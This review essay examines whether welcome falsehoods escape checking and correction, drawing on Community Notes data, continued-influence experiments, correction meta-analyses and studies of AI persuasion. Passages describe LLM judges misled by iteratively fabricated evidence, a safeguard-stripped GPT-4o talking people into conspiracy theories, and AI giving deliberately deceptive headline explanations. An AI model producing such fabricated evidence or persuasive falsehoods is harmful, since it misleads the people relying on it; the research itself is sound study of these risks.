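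These figures probably overstate how well the system catches congruent falsehoods. Even Bertani and colleagues' figure for posts, that about 13% of those with at least one note ever display one, includes only posts that somebody doubted enough to write a note about. If the harm version of the nickel study circulates among supporters and nobody questions it, the statistics don't include it. Researchers have not directly compared coverage of congruent and contrarian falsehoods, which would require an independent search for falsehoods that no volunteer had noticed.

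One remedy is to bring in corrections from places where critics have already challenged a claim. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026 and searched for them on Bluesky, a rival platform. They found 140 of the claims there, with 916 matches between claims and posts. In 48% of these matches, the note was already public on X when the Bluesky post appeared. In a separate test, their automatic matching system was correct on 73% of the English-language matches they checked. Such a system could help an audience with no critics of its own if someone elsewhere had already caught the falsehood.

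### Checking by machine

An automated checker can look into a claim without a political motive, so it could catch falsehoods that partisans leave unchecked because they favor their own side. X already lets AI systems write notes, and Arora and colleagues cite a field test in which raters scored AI-written notes higher than human-written ones on the same posts. But people still rate the notes, so an AI-written correction to the nickel study would need approval from both supporters and opponents of regulation.

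Platforms could use software instead of the raters to judge posts. Software that matches posts to earlier fact-checks will miss a new forgery, and software that checks each statement separately will miss paltering, which misleads using only true statements. A language model can instead judge the whole message using its general knowledge. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judgements hold up when a false claim comes with fabricated evidence.

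Their procedure, MisBelief, starts from a genuine news article. GPT-4.1 turns it into a false claim at one of three levels of difficulty, from an obvious falsehood to a subtle distortion of the article. Three copies of the model then produce evidence for the claim. One drafts it, the second looks for conflicts with well-known facts, and the third rewrites the draft to remove those conflicts. The last two steps repeat for several rounds. The researchers made 4,800 such cases and asked seven models, counting one twice because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning, to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the subtle distortions included the following:

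| Model | No evidence | First draft | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The fabricated evidence raised the models' belief ratings by an average of 93%. The first drafts had almost no effect, and they slightly lowered GPT-5's belief. The large increase came after rewriting removed whatever clashed with what the model already knew. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to mislead, perhaps because it built on the premises it was given instead of checking them. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

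This resembles the human pattern, in which people check a falsehood less when it fits their existing beliefs. But the rewriting may also have made the evidence more detailed and better written, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fit. The rise in belief may also have been reasonable, because a judge who receives apparently credible evidence and can't investigate it should usually become more confident, and the models couldn't look up sources. A checker with a search engine could at least notice that the university had no record of the nickel study. Because all the claims were false, the results can't show whether the models became worse at telling true claims from false ones or were just more willing to believe any claim that came with evidence. GPT-5 was the strongest model tested, and OpenAI has since released better ones.

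Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which a second model read the evidence first and added a warning about the intent behind it. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's average belief in the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above its average of 1.94 without the evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries, and warnings from other models helped less.

To show that intent is detectable, the researchers report that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting the claim. But genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this doesn't show that a model can tell deception from honest argument. The warnings may also work only by making a model more suspicious of everything, which could be checked by testing them on accurate claims with real evidence.

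An automated judge might also share the blind spots of the people whose writing it learned from. The MisBelief experiments don't test this inference. Human experts rated the fabricated evidence fairly credible, at 3.79 out of 5 on average, but nobody compared the models' mistakes with those of an audience that held a particular belief.

The inference is weaker for disputed subjects than for settled ones. A model has probably been trained on arguments from both environmental campaigners and industry, so it may have learned objections to the nickel study that the campaigners' newsletter never prints. If nearly everyone who wrote about a subject believed the same thing, the model would have few objections to learn.

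Researchers could test this by giving the same mix of true and false claims to a model and to groups of people with known beliefs, then checking whether the model more often misses falsehoods that suit one group's beliefs than those that suit another's. The answer would matter for persuasion experiments that use AI models as judges.

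## Do corrections work less well when the falsehood was welcome?

A correction is the last chance to deal with a falsehood that readers, critics and software have missed or caught too late. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that corrections often leave some of a falsehood's influence in place, even on subjects nobody has strong feelings about. To support the thesis, studies would have to show that corrections remove less of a falsehood's influence when it fits people's beliefs than when it contradicts them, not just that some influence remains.

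### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment on the continued influence effect uses a nonpolitical story. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert gave 61 University of Michigan students a booklet of thirteen short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fourth message, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. In the fifth, the police have reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next few messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain.

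Each student read one of three versions. In the first, a police investigator says in the eleventh message that the closet had been empty. In the second, nobody corrects the claim. In the third, the closet is empty from the start, and a shop across the street sells the paint and gas, so these students read about paint and gas but never saw the false claim.

The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and then filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages, and ten more required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A scorer who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted the story of carelessly stored paint and gas.

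Students gave an average of 3.9 such answers if they saw the falsehood without a correction, 3.4 if they also saw the correction, and 1.1 if they never saw the falsehood. The correction therefore removed only about a sixth of the falsehood's influence, and that reduction was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of the students who read the correction could recall it, and when the researchers asked all the students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named the paint and gas.

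Even the students who never saw the falsehood scored above zero, partly because the count includes any answer that blames carelessness, which people can suspect without reading about a closet full of paint. Without this group, the researchers could not have told the falsehood's influence from ordinary guesses about fires.

The gap between the direct question and the inference questions also matters for later research. Many political experiments ask people how much they believe a claim just after telling them it is false. Someone can answer correctly and still rely on the claim when reasoning about something else.

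### Why people keep using a claim they know is false

Johnson and Seifert thought the students kept relying on the paint and gas because nothing else in the story explained the smoke and explosions. A correction that only says the closet was empty leaves a gap in the reader's account of what happened. They tested this with another 81 students by giving some of them a replacement explanation, a report that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums. The average numbers of answers were as follows:

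| What the students read | Answers blaming paint, gas or carelessness | Answers blaming arson |
|---|---|---|
| The falsehood, with no correction | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| The falsehood, then "the closet was empty" | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| The falsehood, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| No falsehood, and signs of arson | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The correction alone again had almost no effect. When students also read that arson was the cause, they blamed the paint and gas much less, and their answers came close to those of students who had never seen the falsehood. Across both memory tests, though, students who had read the falsehood and then the arson report still made an average of 3.3 references to the paint and gas as if they had been there, compared with 0.3 for students who had read only about arson.

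The other leading explanation concerns memory. A reader may remember both the claim and the correction but, when asked about explosions, recall the paint without the correction. Or the reader may never have connected the correction to the conclusions already drawn from the claim. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, describe an older version of this idea, in which people fail to trace and revise the inferences they made before the correction. That can't be the whole explanation, because Johnson and Seifert had found in 1992 that the falsehood also influences inferences people could only have made after the correction.

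Memory does seem to matter over longer periods. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) report in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* that people revise their beliefs very well immediately after a correction but seldom sustain the change, and that those who forget the correction are more likely to drift back. The two explanations are compatible. A reader who has nothing to replace the false cause may keep relying on it right after the correction, while a reader who accepted the correction may have forgotten it a month later.

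Both explanations give reason to expect corrections to work less well on congruent falsehoods, even if nobody wants to believe them. Suppose the university announces that it never ran the nickel study. The announcement leaves the crowded clinic unexplained, and a supporter of regulation, who already thinks the dust is harmful, has no other cause in mind. An opponent may readily think of pollen or a bad winter. The supporter also talks and reads about the dust more often, in ways that bring back the asthma figure but rarely the announcement. The warehouse experiments can't test these predictions because their story about a stationery closet doesn't involve anyone's loyalties.

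The gap explanation suggests how to write a better correction. The university could say who forged the study and why, or give the real asthma rate and its known causes. A debriefing that only tells participants a claim was false is the kind of correction that worked worst in the warehouse experiment.

### Do partisans resist the correction?

Research on political corrections became famous for a result more alarming than continued influence, the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. In a 2010 paper, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. In one from 2005, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction believed the claim more strongly than conservatives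 who read the article without it.

The result did not recur when Nyhan and Reifler ran a similar test in 2006. According to Swire and colleagues, conservatives that year moved toward the correct belief, and Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to them. Vidigal and Jerit (2022) also complain that researchers have concentrated on partisanship and neglected how much people care about an issue. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and the same pattern would appear if the 2005 finding were due to chance.

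Other researchers then looked for backfire, in which a correction makes people believe a welcome falsehood more, and mostly failed to find it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing issues on which they expected resistance, and found no reliable backfire. Swire and colleagues found none in either of their experiments on Donald Trump's statements. Belief in the false statements always ended up lower than before the correction.

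Even if corrections don't backfire, they could still work less well on welcome falsehoods. The best evidence that they do comes from *Political Attitudes and the Processing of Misinformation Corrections* (Ecker and Ang, 2019). Ecker and Ang showed Australians fictional reports of misconduct by left-wing and right-wing politicians, then retracted them. Participants' politics affected how they handled the retractions, particularly when the falsehood was a general claim rather than a single event, and when it suited conservatives. For example, a conservative might accept that one left-wing politician took no bribe, but be slower to give up the idea that left-wing politicians are corrupt.

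*Corrections of Political Misinformation* (Ecker, Sze and Andreotta, 2020), a larger American study, failed to reproduce this. The researchers told 429 Democrats and Republicans that politicians from one party were more likely to embezzle money, and retracted the claim for some of them. They then used inference questions to measure how much participants relied on the claim in their reasoning. This varied by participants' party, but the retraction worked equally well for Democrats and Republicans. Republicans showed some signs of a stronger emotional reaction than Democrats to accusations against their own side, but this didn't make the correction less effective.

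The American study deserves more weight. It used a general assertion, the kind of falsehood that had produced the partisan difference in Australia, so its test was no easier. It also had about 90 to 115 people in each combination of party and accusation, compared with 40 in the comparable Australian groups. However, the Australians were undergraduates, and the researchers call their American group a convenience sample, so neither study shows how a whole country would respond.

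Corrections seem to work less well when people like the source of the falsehood. In survey experiments, Quaranta and Arrigoni (2025), *Politicians' misinformation, its correction and partisanship in Italy*, found that corrections generally reduced agreement with politicians' false statements, but that people with warmer feelings towards the politician were more likely to resist them. This supports the thesis for falsehoods that are welcome because of who said them. A resident who learns about the nickel study from a politician they admire may give up the claim less readily than one who reads about it on an anonymous website, even if both find it equally plausible.

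### A weaker correction or a stronger starting belief

People who find a falsehood agreeable usually believe it more before a correction, so they will also believe it more afterwards, even if the correction works just as well on them. This may explain much of their apparent resistance to corrections. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose researchers ask residents of the smelter town why the local clinic is crowded, and record how many blame the dust.

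| Residents | Never saw the forged study | Saw it | Saw it and the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of regulation | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Opponents of regulation | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The forged study raises the figure by 20 points on each side, and the correction lowers it by 10. Supporters end up 40 points above opponents, the same gap as among people who had never heard of the study. A researcher who looked only at the last column might take that gap as evidence that supporters had ignored the correction. After the correction, supporters are still off by 10 points, at 70% instead of 60%, and opponents are off by the same amount.

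The correction also shouldn't bring supporters below 60%. The university's announcement shows that one study was fake, not that the dust is harmless, so a supporter who returns to their earlier view has responded as they should.

Experiments have produced patterns like this. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which people read a fictitious report of a liquor store robbery. In the report, police first suspected Aboriginal Australians and later withdrew the suspicion. Some participants still said the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers because they spoke an Aboriginal language, a detail the report never mentioned. More prejudiced participants relied on the falsehood more overall, but the correction reduced their reliance by about as much as it did for others. The American embezzlement study had the same result with political party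 in place of prejudice.

Corrections can also fall short because some falsehoods change attitudes more in the first place. In one of the studies in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative false messages equally. The corrections could undo the effect of the positive messages, but some of the effect of the negative ones remained because it had been larger. A falsehood that fits readers' beliefs could also have a larger initial effect if they accept it without checking. It might instead change their attitudes very little, because people who already agree have less room to become surer.

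Measuring changes in belief in percentage points can also make firm believers appear more resistant to correction than they are. If a correction divides each resident's odds on a claim by four, a resident who was 95% sure falls to 83%, a drop of 12 points, while one who was 50% sure falls to 20%, a drop of 30. Both gave the correction the same weight, but researchers comparing the drops in points could mistake the smaller one for motivated resistance. Equal drops in points can also hide a difference, because a firm believer has to respond more strongly to the evidence than an undecided person to fall by the same amount.

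A study could separate most of these possibilities by comparing three groups on each side: people who never saw the falsehood, people who saw only the falsehood, and people who saw both the falsehood and the correction. Few studies of partisanship have all three. The American embezzlement study compared people who did and did not read a retraction, so it shows how much of the falsehood's influence the retraction removed but not how much was left. Tests of whether people give up beliefs induced by a chatbot need the same three groups.

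### What the meta-analyses show

Single studies have conflicting results on whether corrections work less well when the falsehood was welcome. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, consistently show that corrections reduce belief on average. They are less consistent on how large the reduction is and what happens when a correction is unwelcome.

Dolan (2018), in *Political misinformation is harder to correct than health misinformation*, reports on a meta-analysis of 65 studies. Corrections had a moderate effect overall, but a smaller one on political falsehoods than on health falsehoods, especially among educated people. This fits the idea that knowledgeable partisans defend their side. But the meta-analysis compared topics, not welcome and unwelcome falsehoods on the same topic, and political falsehoods may be harder to correct for other reasons, such as vaguer wording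 or weaker evidence against them.

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections about science that seemed much more pessimistic. They wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation did not succeed on average. After they corrected some errors in their data, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval −0.04 to 0.26), which is not reliably different from zero.

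Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this number mixes two quantities. The correction effect is how much less people believe a falsehood after reading a correction. The persistence effect is how much more they still believe it than people who never saw the falsehood. Chan and Albarracín had counted persistence as a negative number when combining the two.

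The psychologist Joe Simmons had made the same point a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025). He compares the calculation to judging the diet of someone who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with minus five for the pounds not lost gives zero, even though the diet worked. Simmons analysed the two quantities separately and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39, both clearly different from zero.

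A little algebra shows what the combined number measures. Let *M* be the amount by which a falsehood raises belief and *C* the amount that the correction takes away, so that *M* − *C* remains. The average of the success and the failure is

½ × [*C* − (*M* − *C*)] = *C* − ½*M*.

This is zero when *C* is half of *M*, so a combined effect of zero means that corrections remove about half of a falsehood's influence, not that they do nothing.

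Chan and Albarracín don't dispute the separate results. They told Simmons that they had integrated the effects with an established multivariate method rather than simply averaging them. They put their correction effect at 0.39 and their persistence effect at 0.34. If both figures described the same experiments, the total influence would have been 0.73, and corrections would have removed 0.39 of it, or 53%. In their formal reply (2025), they explain that "debunking" in their paper meant eliminating a misconception, not just reducing it.

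The reply gives two reasons for combining the effects. First, only 28% of the experiments measured both, so analysing either one alone discards a lot of data. Second, the two kinds of research seem to have opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections may leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave successful ones unpublished, so combining the two produced a more balanced set of results. These are good reasons to be careful with the separate averages, but the combined number still isn't a good measure of whether corrections help, which is what most readers would want to know.

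The two sides also disagree about how much confusion the paper caused. Butler and colleagues found that 35% of the 52 papers citing it treated it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín examined the same papers and counted six, or 12%. An independent reanalysis, *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results but found that the effect was statistically significant under other standard methods.

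This dispute is about corrections of science in general. The results relevant to welcome falsehoods are in the supplement to *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), where Chan and Albarracín list eight features that might affect how well a correction works. One is congeniality, meaning whether the correction agrees with the reader's attitudes, as it does when the falsehood contradicted them. Corrections worked better when they were detailed, when readers probably knew the topic and when the issue was not politically polarised, but Chan and Albarracín don't report that congeniality made a difference.

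The meta-analysis could hardly have detected a difference. In the first 45 numbered studies in the supplement, only six effects count as congenial corrections, and all six come from the Australian and American partisan experiments described above, so the meta-analysis adds little independent evidence. Several of the Australian effect sizes are implausibly large, but their direction is informative. Retracting an accusation against the left-wing party affected right-wing readers much less than left-wing ones, while retracting an accusation against the right-wing party affected both about equally.

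The finding that corrections work less well on polarised issues doesn't show that they work less well when the falsehood was welcome. An issue such as climate change divides people whichever claim a researcher tests, and a correction about it may be welcome to half the participants. Corrections might work less well on such issues because people on both sides have already heard the arguments and made up their minds.

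A 2020 meta-analysis of political fact-checking by Nathan Walter and colleagues gives the thesis more support. In a passage that appears in Chan and Albarracín's reply, Walter and colleagues conclude that fact-checks can strengthen people's existing convictions but are much less able to correct falsehoods when doing so contradicts those convictions. They also found that fact-checks had less effect in more realistic experiments. Their paper is the clearest meta-analytic evidence that welcome falsehoods are harder to correct. But it covers studies with many different designs, and combining studies that share the problem of unequal starting beliefs doesn't remove that problem.

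### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

People often accept a correction without changing their attitude to the person who made the false claim or to the policy it supported. Swire and colleagues found that both Trump's supporters and his opponents believed his false statements less after reading fact-checks, but their feelings towards him and their voting intentions did not change. Nyhan and others found the same. In eight experiments during the 2020 American election, Coppock and colleagues (2023) found that fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but had very small effects on attitudes.

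*Would I lie to you?* (Prike, Reason and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which participants saw four times as many false statements as true ones from a politician. Americans' support then fell slightly, even for a politician they favoured. Australian participants were less forgiving, and their support fell six times as much.

Prike and colleagues ran two experiments, with 248 and 222 people in Britain. Participants rated true and false statements that four members of parliament had really made, read a fact-check of each statement and rated it again. Belief in the false statements fell even when the politician belonged to the participant's own party, and so did willingness to vote for that politician. Willingness to vote for politicians from the other party hardly changed, but it was already low and had little room to fall, so the difference isn't evidence that people punish their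 own side more harshly.

These experiments tested corrections under favourable conditions. Participants read each fact-check immediately after the false statement, saw a reminder of their earlier rating, and then gave a new rating. Many would have realised which answer the researchers considered right. Prike and colleagues note that people often rely more on a corrected falsehood when researchers ask indirect questions, as Johnson and Seifert did.

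Some of the statements were also on subjects few people care about. For example, the Labour politician Kate Hoey said that the number of helicopters over London had increased greatly, when the average had fallen from 58 flights a day in 2007 to 36.5 in 2013. A Labour supporter can stop believing her claim without changing any of their political beliefs. The experiments are therefore better evidence about trust in a politician than about falsehoods that match a cherished belief.

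People whose attitudes don't change after a correction aren't necessarily stubborn. Someone may support a politician because of taxes, abortion and a dislike of the alternative, and four false statements affect none of those reasons. Voters may also have assumed all along that politicians say false things, in which case an accurate fact-check wouldn't surprise them.

The same applies to a policy. If a resident was 85% sure that the nickel dust causes asthma before reading the forged study and 98% sure afterwards, a fully effective correction brings them back to 85%. They supported a tighter limit at both levels, so a survey that asks only whether they support it will record no effect from the forgery or the correction. To detect either effect, the survey would have to ask how sure they are, or how much they would give up to get the limit.

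In other cases the falsehood changes the attitude, and the correction does not change it back. The political scientist Emily Thorson calls these lingering effects "belief echoes". Someone who hears that a candidate took money from a criminal may come to dislike the candidate and keep some of that dislike after learning the story was false. Researchers who measure attitudes only after the correction can't tell whether the falsehood created an attitude or the attitude never depended on it. As with beliefs, they need a comparison with people who never saw the false claim.

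### Who should deliver the correction?

If partisans mistrust the other side, they may reject its fact-checks as well as its news. Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris, Steve Rathje, Annie Duke and Jay Van Bavel tested this in a preprint, which Duke summarises in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*. Corrections reduced belief in false political tweets on average. But when the fact-checker belonged to the opposing party, people were more likely to believe the falsehood more after the correction than before.

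A weaker correction could produce this result on its own, even though it looks like the backfire effect returning under particular conditions. When people rate a claim twice, some give a higher rating the second time by chance. A correction that lowers everyone's belief only a little hides fewer of these chance increases than one that lowers it a lot. The finding is therefore good evidence that corrections from opponents work less well, but weaker evidence that they strengthen anyone's belief in the falsehood.

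In the same experiments, according to Duke, seeing a false claim from a member of one's own party had five times as large an effect as the correction. Even after partisans came to believe the claim less, their views remained far from those of people on the other side. This gap is mostly a difference in starting belief, but it means that a correction that works equally well on everyone can still leave most of the original audience believing the claim.

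Corrections might work better when they come from the audience's own side than from opponents. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that rumours about health care reform were easier to correct when Republicans debunked them against their party's interest. Swire and colleagues expected something similar with Trump's statements, but the source of the explanation mattered less than they had predicted, and less than whether participants supported Trump. They suggest that the statements they tested may not have touched Republican values closely enough for the source to matter. Republicans who did not support Trump seemed to respond best to a correction from a Republican, but the researchers noticed this only after looking at the data and say it needs replicating.

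Traits other than a source's party also affect whether people believe its correction. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports a preregistered experiment on scientific claims, in which people believed a correction more when its source had expertise and integrity. Corrections also worked better when labelled as a fact-check than when presented as one side of a scientific disagreement. For the nickel study, this favours a plain statement from the university that no such research took place over a rival expert's criticism of the sample, which would make the forgery look like one side of a genuine debate.

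The people most willing to write corrections are often unlikely to persuade the audience. As on Birdwatch, challenges to a falsehood that fits a group's beliefs will usually come from the group's opponents. If the smelter company exposes the forged study, supporters of regulation have an obvious reason to doubt the company's claim. They would probably find the same facts more convincing in the environmental group's newsletter, but its editors are unlikely to have looked for them.

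## Can AI talk people into false beliefs, and do those beliefs survive correction?

Researchers have used chatbots both to create false beliefs and to remove them. But the largest experiments are about political opinions, and they show most clearly how talking with AI changes people's minds.

### Persuasion by quantity

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The model argued for a position the researchers assigned, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

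Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than that simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

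About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, with 30% of them, or six to seven, inaccurate. The average condition in their experiments had 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, with 16% of them, or about one, inaccurate.

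The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot made to produce enough facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

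*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports tests of chatbots during election campaigns. According to Science News, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in late summer 2024, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that backed one of them. Participants whose chatbot backed the opposing candidate moved two to four points towards that candidate. Before elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. A chatbot that backed the participant's own candidate had little effect, though committed supporters were already near the top of the scale.

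Scientific American reports that these chatbots were less persuasive when they gave no evidence, and that those arguing for right-leaning candidates made many more inaccurate claims. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) notes that this imbalance appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

The people being persuaded rarely notice the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments comparing AI with human persuaders on British policy questions and on raising money for charity. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On policy, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, some of whom were world champions.

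The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This supports the importance of quantity more strongly than the 2025 correlation does, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the limited AI. But the limit also made the messages shorter and slower, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

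Afterwards, participants rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

These results make prior agreement with the AI look less important to whether people accept its false claims. Many participants began by opposing the AI's position and still missed its errors, perhaps because few people can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes. But the correlation combines supporters and opponents, so it can't show whether opponents noticed more errors.

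### What personalisation adds

If a falsehood works better when it fits the audience, an AI that knows its audience should have an advantage. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing the AI's messages. The simplest was to show the model the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two used such information, along with details like age and party, to train either the model itself or a system that picked the most promising reply.

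Together these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about a twentieth. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

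Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) take a more favorable view of tailoring messages to an audience. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, they write that most scholars accept that it works, but acknowledge a dispute over its main assumption, that different groups respond differently to the same message.

The small gain counts against one version of the thesis. A propagandist who tailors an argument to each listener's beliefs probably won't be much more persuasive than one who sends everyone the same long list of facts.

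However, the forger in the smelter town changed the conclusion itself, so that each side received a study it would like. Personalisation in Hackenburg and colleagues' sense would mean using different arguments to persuade supporters and opponents of regulation of the same conclusion, for example that the town needs a tighter limit. The personalisation experiments kept the conclusion fixed, and they measured how far opinions moved, not whether anyone caught a false claim. People could be less likely to check a falsehood chosen to fit them, even if it changes their opinions very little.

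The comparison also understates the amount of tailoring in conversation, because participants in the "unpersonalised" groups typed their own objections and the model answered them. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that difference may come from answers that fit the person, but a conversation also has room for more claims. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, so this indirect evidence for tailoring is uncertain.

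### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Opinions about housing or tax policy are not simply true or false, so changing them is not the same as creating a false belief. Four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing whether AI can create false beliefs.

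Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. They then rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100, and only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued either for or against the theory. After the conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes, they rated the theory again.

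In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and had much the same results, so OpenAI's safeguards at the time did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories.

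In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. This difference doesn't show in the averages. The AI more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it than that it was certainly true.

Every group had a persuasive conversation, so some of each change could have come from simply thinking about the theory for longer. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned. The theories may also not all have been false. Participants chose their own, and one common choice was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains disputed.

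Participants in the first two experiments rated the AI that promoted the theory more favourably than the AI that argued against it. In the first, they gave its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the other AI's. They also found it more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more.

The paper contradicts itself about which AI people rated more favourably. In their discussion, Costello and colleagues say it was the one that promoted conspiracies, but one sentence about all four experiments combined reports higher ratings for the one that argued against them. That sentence probably has the two labels swapped. It gives a difference in trust of 0.09 standard deviations, almost exactly the difference in the first two experiments but in the opposite direction. For the other ratings to reverse as described, people in the fourth experiment would have had to prefer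 the AI that argued against conspiracies by more than a full standard deviation.

The researchers offer an explanation that supports the thesis. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI that argued against a theory challenged their judgement, while the AI that argued for it affirmed their judgement. Even undecided people may be more comfortable with a source that takes the side they half believe.

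### False explanations for headlines

A study of news headlines seems to show that AI misleads people more effectively than it informs them. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate twenty headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict on each headline, sometimes with an explanation, and participants could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the AI defended it by describing a nationwide bus tour.

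In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones.

That last result doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments, because they had more room to shift people's beliefs. People usually lean toward the correct answer about a headline before reading an explanation, so an honest explanation mostly agrees with them and can't move them much further. In the conspiracy experiments, participants started near the middle of the scale, with about equal room to move either way, and the AI moved them about as far in each direction.

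Readers caught some bad reasoning. For false headlines, deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less effective when they did not logically support the verdict. But people who scored high on puzzles that test reflective thinking were not reliably protected, and people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this second result. The explanations may instead have matched things these people already knew, but the study measured only how knowledgeable they thought they were. The explanations came from GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

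### Misleading people with accurate claims

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief now rose by only 4.6 points. The instruction did not weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which explains part of the reduction. In the others, the model kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction.

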